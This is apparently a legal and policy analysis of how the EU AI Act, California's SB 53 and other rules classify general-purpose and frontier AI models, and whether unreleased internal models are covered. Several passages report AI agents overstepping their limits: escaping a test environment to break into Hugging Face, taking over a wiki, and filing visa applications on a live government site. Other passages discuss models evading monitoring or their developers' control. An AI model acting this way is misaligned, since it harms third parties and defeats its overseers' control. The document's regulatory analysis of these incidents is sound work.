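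The AI Office sent its first requests for information to GPAI providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU, so it saw the process closely but also has clients to advise. Each request was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties under Article 55.

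In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests. The requests covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of how people use the models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. It did not send requests to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some, so a company that received none cannot conclude that its model is outside the upper tier.

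The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

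The copyright requests are the broadest known use of the lower-tier definition. Only providers of general-purpose models have to publish a training-data summary, so the AI Office must have thought these companies were probably covered. A request is weaker than a ruling, since a company can reply that its model is too narrow or is not on the European market. It is unclear whether any has done so.

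OpenAI and Anthropic are the only publicly named recipients of the safety questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office questioned both companies after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems and the Office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The topics match those Virkkunen described in August, so these are probably the same requests. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents, presumably in part because a model still in testing may not be on the market.

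In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It did not ask whether the models have systemic risk, which it seems to treat as settled for the largest developers. The dispute is now about what those developers must do about that risk.

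### The weight of guidelines that bind nobody

The Commission can change the 10^23 figure much more easily than the 10^25 figure, because the 10^23 figure is in its own Guidelines, which it can rewrite itself. It changed that figure by a factor of ten between April and July 2025, after a one-month consultation. The 10^25 figure is in the Act, and to change it the Commission must adopt a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states can block.

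The AI Office is likely to use the 10^23 test, which is not binding, to decide which companies to question. Companies must answer formal requests, and Euractiv reports that a company that ignores one can expect a second request and then possibly a fine. A company can therefore be required to answer a request based on the test before any court has considered whether the 10^23 figure is right.

A small developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^22 operations, just below the Guidelines' threshold of 10^23, has a good argument that the rules do not apply to it, but the Commission has reserved the right to judge each case individually. The Commission also states that the Guidelines do not apply to EU laws other than the AI Act, including those on liability. Someone suing over harm from a model would therefore gain little from showing that it exceeded the threshold.

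### Too many models, too little checking

One objection is that the lower threshold catches too many small models. Clark's estimate of $10 million for a training run of 10^25 operations, based on 2024 prices, implies a cost of about $100,000 for a run of 10^23, which a small start-up could afford. The company would then have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, even if nobody considered its model dangerous. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* also notes that companies find the technical distinctions in the rules hard to interpret and have complained about this.

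The argument for the threshold is that these duties serve copyright holders and businesses that build on a model, who need information about small models as well as large ones. Providers of open-source models can avoid most of the documentation, and raising the threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 spared some of the smallest developers. On balance the 10^23 threshold seems tolerable, though more developers will bear the burden as training gets cheaper.

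The objection is stronger for the upper tier, where the duties are much heavier. The chairs of the Code of Practice's safety chapter had repeatedly told the AI Office this, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. The rebuttal procedure can remove models that do not belong in the tier, but only one at a time, and only if the provider is willing to tell the Commission that its new model is not among the best.

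Safety advocates object that the Commission relies too much on what providers declare. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was among those who joined them. A study by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two criticisms are connected because checking a compute figure takes skilled staff.

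*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure for an evaluation. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have, and the Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. An evaluation could show that a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations is as capable as the most advanced models. But the Commission first has to select that model for evaluation, and a provider that wrongly calculates its training compute as 9 × 10^24 sends no notification to draw attention to it.

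Publishing the list would help with this and would take little effort. Rival developers, researchers and business customers could see which models were missing and tell the AI Office, which already has a complaints tool and a channel for whistleblowers. Without the list, they cannot tell whether a provider notified the Commission, won an exemption or never reported its model.

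## Whether models that are never released are covered

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), adds that OpenAI never planned to release that model. Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market, so it is unclear whether the Act applied to this one.

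### The research exclusion

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act excludes models that a developer uses for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model or system goes on the market or into service. On a plain reading, a laboratory that trains and tests a model of any size but does not release it has no obligations under the Act.

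Much then depends on the meaning of "placing on the market", which Articles 3(9) and 3(10) define as the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The definitions do not mention customers or the public.

The exclusion must also be somewhat narrower than it looks. The duty to notify the Commission of a very large training run can begin before the model exists, which would make little sense if no model could count as general-purpose until its release. Under the Code of Practice, signatories similarly commit to assess systemic risks during development. But both rules would still make sense if they covered only models intended for customers, so a company with no plans to sell a model could argue that neither applies to it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum for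 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warns against confusing these early duties with the question of internal use.

### Four readings that reach internal use

Pistillo finds four phrases in Article 2(1) that could cover AI a company uses only in-house. All four readings are based on AI systems, although the systemic-risk duties apply to model providers.

The most natural argument that the EU AI Act covers unreleased models relies on "putting into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its European staff an internal coding agent has arguably done this, since "own use" is hard to read as anything but internal use. However, Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service only for systems, and for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Because lawmakers used both phrases in the same sentence,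 a court would probably treat the difference as deliberate.

Another reading would cover internal models directly by interpreting "placing on the market" more broadly. The Commission's handbook on EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and one EU regulation extends it to use in a trader's own business. The Commission's Guidelines also list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. But supplying something to a market normally requires a second party, and Pistillo concedes that this reading would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

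The Act also applies to deployers located in the EU, and a deployer is anyone using an AI system under its own authority. The European office of an American laboratory fits that description, but this makes the office responsible as a user, while the duties to assess systemic risk and report serious incidents fall on the model's provider.

Finally, the Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. In Pistillo's example, a foreign laboratory automates its research with an internal system and shares the results with its European staff. This reading is the broadest, and perhaps too broad, since an internal assistant in San Francisco would fall under EU law if someone in Paris read a memo drafted with it. It also fits an escaped agent poorly, because it is hard to call a break-in an output that anyone in the EU "uses".

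### From the system to the model

Pistillo uses recital 97 to extend the argument from systems to models. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, files and computing power to do useful work, so almost any model that a laboratory's staff rely on will be part of a system. If some of those staff are in the EU, the system is arguably in service there, and the model would then count as placed on the market. Pistillo considers this argument more persuasive than reading the definition more broadly.

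Andrš similarly argues in *Lawfare* that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. Apollo Research's own summary of the memorandum, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), is more guarded. It calls the matter an open question and accepts that internal models are "not obviously within the scope".

The argument's weak point is its reliance on recital 97. EU courts use recitals to interpret an act's provisions, but not to depart from them. Pistillo uses this rule to dismiss recital 109, which seems to widen the exemption for scientific research, so it is fair to apply the rule to recital 97 too. Pistillo could reply that recital 97 only clarifies what "placing on the market" means. That is plausible, but the Act already defines the phrase, and the definition does not mention building a model into a system.

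Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exempts a good deal of internal use, but the exemption would be unnecessary if internal use were never covered.

The dispute is then about whether an internal model is essential to the company's product. A model that only sorts invoices is probably exempt, but one that writes much of the code for the next commercial model is harder to exempt. Andrš notes that AI companies have made several statements about how heavily they use AI in their own research. The Commission could quote those statements as evidence that the internal models are essential to the product.

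### When research is exempt

A model is not exempt just because it is called a "research model". Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25 also exempts product-oriented research, but only until the model or system is put into service or placed on the market.

The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research aims to develop a product or process and can be as large as full-scale production. By analogy, the exemption would cover "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, but not a system that a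 laboratory uses to improve its training methods.

The comparison with the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, works better for purpose than for scale. The collider's purpose is plainly scientific, and the EU's data protection regulation counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific too. A laboratory's lawyers would certainly cite that regulation. But purpose is not a clear test either, because a learning method that researchers develop out of curiosity may end up in the next product.

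OpenAI's best defence for the model in the Hugging Face incident is probably the testing exclusion in Article 2(8). If OpenAI's staff had not yet started using the model for work, the exercise looks like testing before the model went into service. If they were already using it, and some of them were in the EU, the model was arguably in service, and further testing would not change that. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission much, since OpenAI had set up an artificial environment and the models reached the real world by escaping from it.

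### Why the incident was reportable

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Providers therefore have to report an incident only if the Act covers a model involved and the harm is serious enough, and a similar incident might not meet both conditions.

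OpenAI's report gives the research model the broadest confirmed role, which implies that other models had smaller ones. If any of those was a systemic-risk model already on the EU market, OpenAI had a duty to report, regardless of the research model's status. If only an unreleased model had escaped, the duty would depend on how Article 2(1) is read, which is contested. The Commission could also argue that a research model is already legally on the market if it shares its pre-training with a commercial model, because the Commission's Guidelines count models from the same large pre-training run as one model.

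Whether the harm counts as a serious incident is also open to argument. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, examines the definition in Article 3(49), which covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. Breaking into a company's systems might qualify as serious harm to property, or as a breach of rights if the intruder obtains personal data. A break-in that the victim stops early and repairs cheaply might not qualify. The Code of Practice goes further by setting a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but only its signatories, including OpenAI, have agreed to it.

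OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office and the public, but this does not mean it accepts that the Act covers its internal models. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission takes the same position in its reporting template. A cautious company therefore has good reason to report an incident even if it may later argue that the Act does not apply.

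OpenAI's handling of two other incidents suggests that the rule is hard to apply. It filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, though Hennis doubts the incident was serious enough to require one. The Commission confirmed the filing in September but did not say which article it came under. OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* attributes this information to a Commission spokesperson and adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

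The Commission does not appear to have said publicly which reading of the Act it prefers. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents, most recently in November, but both companies also sell models that the Act covers, so these requests are weak evidence of its view on unreleased ones. Uuk reports that Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face hack are likely to recur. 虎嗅网 cites a Euractiv report that laboratories' internal models may soon come under the EU's safety rules.

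### Internal use in California and Illinois

California's definitions mostly avoid this problem because they depend on training, so a model can meet them without being released. SB 53 also explicitly requires large frontier developers, as Pistillo notes, to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. They must send summaries of any such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

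Even so, state officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This is probably because the statute makes losing control of a frontier model reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law still covered OpenAI's research model if the model exceeded 10^26 operations. In the EU, the break-in was probably serious enough to report, but it is unclear whether the research model was covered.

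虎嗅网 reports that Illinois goes further by naming development as a trigger, although its main disclosure duties still begin when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. California's law also covers development to some extent, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model. The annual independent audit in Illinois may be a more important difference. An auditor checking whether a company follows its own safety framework could look at how it handles unreleased models, and California's law requires no such outside check.

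The White House has taken a less formal approach. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the administration's Super Intelligence Force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. As worded, the demand does not distinguish between released and unreleased models. It also does not specify how serious an incident must be to require disclosure, and the task force had yet to design a reporting process.

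### What depends on the answer

Laboratories often use a model themselves well before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and Pistillo says it is a common view among researchers that the most capable models at any time are internal ones. If the Act's duties begin only at release, a laboratory that decides a model is too dangerous to release can keep using it internally without meeting those duties.

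There are reasonable arguments for not covering internal models. Customers cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, and the Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's effect on the EU market. Regulating every experiment would also slow research, including safety research. The Hugging Face incident weakens the first argument, because a model with no outside users still harmed another company. It weakens the research argument less, but a rule could exempt small controlled experiments while still covering a laboratory's most capable model.

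If internal models were covered, signatories to the Code of Practice would have to evaluate them for the ability to automate AI research, which the Code lists as a source of systemic risk. Laboratories are more likely to use their internal models for such research than the models they release. Pistillo notes that some companies already run these evaluations on their released models.

Whether unreleased models are covered could also affect models already on the market, because the AI Act's upper tier depends on a comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. If unreleased research models do not count as general-purpose models, the comparison is only with models on the market. If they do, the standard rises, and the provider of a released model could argue that its model no longer meets it. The Commission would find it hard to check that argument without seeing the unreleased models.

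Enforcement would be awkward even under the widest reading of the Act. The Commission would achieve nothing by ordering a company to withdraw a model that was never on the market, so it would have to rely on fines and demands for better safeguards. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Those teams would see unreleased models much earlier than the Commission does now, but under the narrow reading they could not require a laboratory to do anything about those models.

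## How developers classify their own models

A developer usually classifies a model before any official has seen it. It estimates the training compute, decides which tier the model falls into, notifies the European Commission if the model crosses the upper threshold, chooses whether to sign the Code of Practice, and publishes a safety framework. Outsiders can see only the signature and the framework, because the estimates and notifications go to regulators or stay inside the company.

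OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers frontier models as California law defines them and general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. It names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU, so OpenAI accepts that it has some. But the framework does not list them or give any model's training compute, so outsiders cannot check how OpenAI classified its models.

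Meta has been more open about compute. Its 2024 technical paper on Llama 3 states that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. But Meta published that figure a year before the EU's duties for such models began, so it was describing an engineering achievement rather than classifying the model for a regulator.

### One document for the law, another for the company

OpenAI already had a safety policy when these laws took effect. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and models that reach Critical also need them during development. Neither threshold depends on training compute. OpenAI keeps this policy alongside the governance framework and says the older policy may define catastrophic risk differently.

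OpenAI sets a much higher threshold for harm in its Preparedness Framework than in the governance framework it wrote for California's statute. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework uses the statute's figures and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

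OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its governance framework set nearly the same capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, with High and Critical renamed Tier 2 and Tier 3 in the governance framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical until it has worked out adequate safeguards. The governance framework does not include that promise for Tier 3. It commits OpenAI to withhold a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and OpenAI judges what is acceptable.

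The law also lengthened OpenAI's list of risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 revision, notes that OpenAI had dropped persuasion as a category. The governance framework adds a similar category, "harmful manipulation", which signatories to the EU's Code must assess. OpenAI has not yet set capability levels for it and calls its approach exploratory.

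OpenAI also uses the phrase "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. This is convenient for a company that wants one set of procedures, but the European definition includes harm to fundamental rights and to society, whereas California's covers mass casualties, very large losses and a few kinds of dangerous conduct. OpenAI's shared definition refers to "severe harm", which is closer to California's definition and too narrow for the EU's.

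Anthropic also separates its legal compliance plan from its voluntary policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over a model. Anthropic keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment.

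There is a decent argument for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the document the state can enforce. Companies would make fewer ambitious promises if each one could lead to a fine, and a voluntary policy lets them promise more than the law requires. But having two documents also lets a company decide which of its promises the state can enforce.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called "critical capability levels". Under its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta starts by identifying catastrophic outcomes, then assesses whether a model would make them possible. xAI's 2025 risk policy relies more on scores on particular benchmarks. All three companies classify models by capability rather than training compute. Developers also draw on each other's methods. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria for choosing risks, and compares some of its internal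 reports to Anthropic's.

In its training-data summary for Ministral 3 8B, Mistral used a statutory category that is unrelated to frontier AI or catastrophic risk.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias.

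The European Commission's list of signatories to the Code has shrunk since April 2026, when it had 28 full signatories. Eight small organisations, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, are no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta has joined. The Commission's page does not explain the removals. Some of the eight may not have been providing general-purpose models, in which case the Code would not have covered anything they did.

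xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said at the time that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The American government objected as well. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the list.

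Refusing to sign the EU's code of practice does not change a model's classification. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, so Meta has the same duties for Llama 3.1 405B as if it had signed. xAI likewise has to meet the transparency and copyright duties by other means.

Signing the safety chapter also does not show whether a company has systemic-risk models. The chapter is meant for the few providers that do, but others may sign it voluntarily if they specify which of their models they will apply it to.

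Signatories get a more predictable test than the Act itself, because the European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. They also gain influence over how officials apply it. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others joined a task force, led by the AI Office, that coordinates on guidance and technical developments. It first met on 30 January 2026.

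### A developer below the upper threshold

A model's classification is easier to check when its developer publishes the inputs, as with Switzerland's Apertus. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released this open language model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. By the Commission's short formula, this training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, 37% below the threshold for presumed systemic risk.

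The developers publish a training-data summary and a Code of Practice document with the model, although neither university is on the Commission's list of signatories. The EU still requires open-source providers to supply a training-data summary and a copyright policy, so these documents are consistent with the model being in the lower tier.

The Swiss team chose an ordinary size for Apertus, although a total somewhat below the threshold could look like an attempt to avoid it. Meta had trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about the same number of tokens in 2024. Nothing in the Apertus figures or in OpenAI's documents indicates that a developer limited compute to stay out of a legal category, but published documents would rarely contain such evidence. A company that cut a planned run by 5% to stay under 10^26 would have no reason to announce it, and without a compute figure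 nobody else would notice.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so wording that a company chose for its own purposes can become legally binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the complaint as a possible first test of the statute.

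OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. For models at that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or escaping their control while the company uses it in-house. The Midas Project argued that the model had reached the threshold and that OpenAI released it without these safeguards.

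OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report published with the model, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

The disputed passage is in a table whose column of required safeguards lists the misalignment safeguards without mentioning autonomy, which supports the Midas Project's reading. In the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, OpenAI wrote that highly capable models could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI reads this explanation as limiting the requirement, while the Midas Project reads it as only giving a reason for it.

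The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because a company that wants to attach a condition to a requirement normally puts it in the requirement. But OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity afterwards, since *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted before the dispute that the text was unclear and that the safeguards might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. This counts against the view of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

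A bigger weakness in OpenAI's position is that the company had no reliable way to apply its own condition. It acknowledged in the system card that it had neither robust tests nor a threshold for long-range autonomy, and it relied on substitutes such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. Its internal safety advisers also judged that the model lacked the ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's position is also harder to defend because, according to the system card, the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and saw it produce new results after tens of hours of analysis.

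OpenAI was not sure that the model was High in cybersecurity, but assumed that it was. It was also unsure whether the model had autonomy, but in that case it relied on the lack of evidence that it did. Assuming autonomy as well would have triggered the safeguards on either reading. It would probably also have delayed the model or its internal use, since OpenAI wrote that its monitoring at the time would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks.

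Nobody in the public dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and SB 53 seems to have relied on the definition of a frontier model. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law, which suggests it accepted that the law applied. Nobody mentioned the model's training compute, which in principle determines whether the law covers it.

The Midas Project could not itself sue OpenAI. According to the law firm Steptoe, only whistleblowers can sue under the Act, and only over retaliation or restrictions on reporting, while the Attorney General enforces the rest. The Act exempts false statements made in good faith, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. That exemption might protect OpenAI if its claim of compliance turned out to be wrong, but failing to follow a framework is a separate violation, and an honest misreading would not obviously excuse it.

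The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced a decision on the complaint since. It did investigate OpenAI over the later Hugging Face incident, and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the state sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The court may never have to decide what the 2025 table meant.

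The Hugging Face incident made OpenAI's defence harder to repeat. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, arguing that a model that hacked another company over a weekend clearly had long-range autonomy. Critics also asked whether the model had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt to development. Johnston thought a plain reading of the framework suggested that it had, but conceded that one test refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and that the break-in might not have shown the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about this, and promised a technical report instead.

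By then OpenAI had designated its governance framework as the document that satisfies SB 53. The promise to halt is only in the older policy, so the Attorney General would find it harder to treat it as a legal duty. That may still be possible, because OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk can violate the law wherever a company makes it.

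### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Developers also propose definitions to legislators. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill, which concerns frontier developers. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the companies and their frontier models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

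Critics cared more about when the government could block a model than about which models the bill covers. The government could block one only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

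Politico noted that this language resembles California's. SB 53 uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define which risks a developer must plan for, whereas Anthropic's draft bill uses them to limit what the government can do, and limits it further by adding the word "imminent". If an evaluator found that a model would probably help a competent group build a biological weapon within two years, the developer would have to address that risk in its Californian framework, but the government might be unable to show that the risk was imminent.

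Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before Congress, and might even make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. The bill would also override some state AI laws. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic accepted that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

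Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft bill by saying that the company had put its published policy ideas into legislative language because congressional offices wanted to see how they would look. Cimino added that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that legislators may treat a company's draft as a template and bargain down from it. This seems right, given how quickly California's legislators borrowed Anthropic's revenue threshold.

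According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI asked Congress in a June 2026 blueprint to write the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. This would let OpenAI keep definitions that it has already based its compliance procedures on.

### Edelman's thesis

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, most fully in *Working Law* (2016). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, and personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as the way to obey the law. Judges gradually accepted them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates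 help determine what it requires.

Frontier AI law fits part of Edelman's account very well. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 partly because, in its view, the bill "would formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill set no particular standards for developers' safety plans and only required companies to explain what they did. The final law also accepts the reports that companies were already publishing about their models, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advises that developers who already disclose the required information in these reports meet the law's reporting duty. California's legislature accepted the companies' documents from the start, whereas the employers Edelman studied had to wait for judges to approve their procedures.

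This does not prove that the companies captured the law. Governor Newsom's experts had also recommended transparency, and a legislature that wants developers to disclose their practices has to start from what they already do. Regulation also influences developers. After OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own policy, the EU's Code led it to address manipulation.

The Midas complaint is a better test of Edelman's thesis. An employer's grievance procedure mostly protected the employer, but under SB 53 a company's policy can be used as evidence against it. OpenAI responded much as Edelman would have expected: it explained what its own policy meant and later wrote a separate document for the regulator. If the Attorney General accepted OpenAI's reading, the company would have decided what the law required of it. The state has not publicly accepted or rejected that reading, so the complaint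 shows only an attempt at this kind of influence.

The thesis applies less well to the definitions themselves. A company has plenty of room to interpret a phrase such as "acceptable levels" of risk, but with a threshold of 10^26 operations it can dispute only how to count them. OpenAI and Anthropic have written their own accounts of how to manage catastrophic risk, but OpenAI accepts the statutory categories as written. To change who is covered, a company generally has to persuade a legislature, as Anthropic did with the revenue test, and either argue its case in public or risk a leak.

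## How evaluators decide which models count as frontier

Evaluators mostly choose which models to test by comparing their performance with that of rival models, rather than by using the statutory thresholds. They rarely know how much compute a developer used, and that figure would not show whether a new model can do something dangerous that earlier ones could not.

### Definitions that move with the field

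The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four developers founded in 2023, now defines frontier models more precisely than it did at first. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", as measured by ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum deliberately made this definition wider than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute to its work. The wide definition has little downside for the Forum, which uses it only for membership. Companies must also show a commitment to safety, and the Forum's *Membership* page lists only six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

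In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar test for deciding which developers independent auditors should examine. To count as frontier AI, a general-purpose model or system must be "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" across a wide range of general tests. In their view, the main difference from the Forum's definition is that theirs also covers systems. A company that adds major features, such as tool use, to someone else's frontier model can therefore be a frontier developer too.

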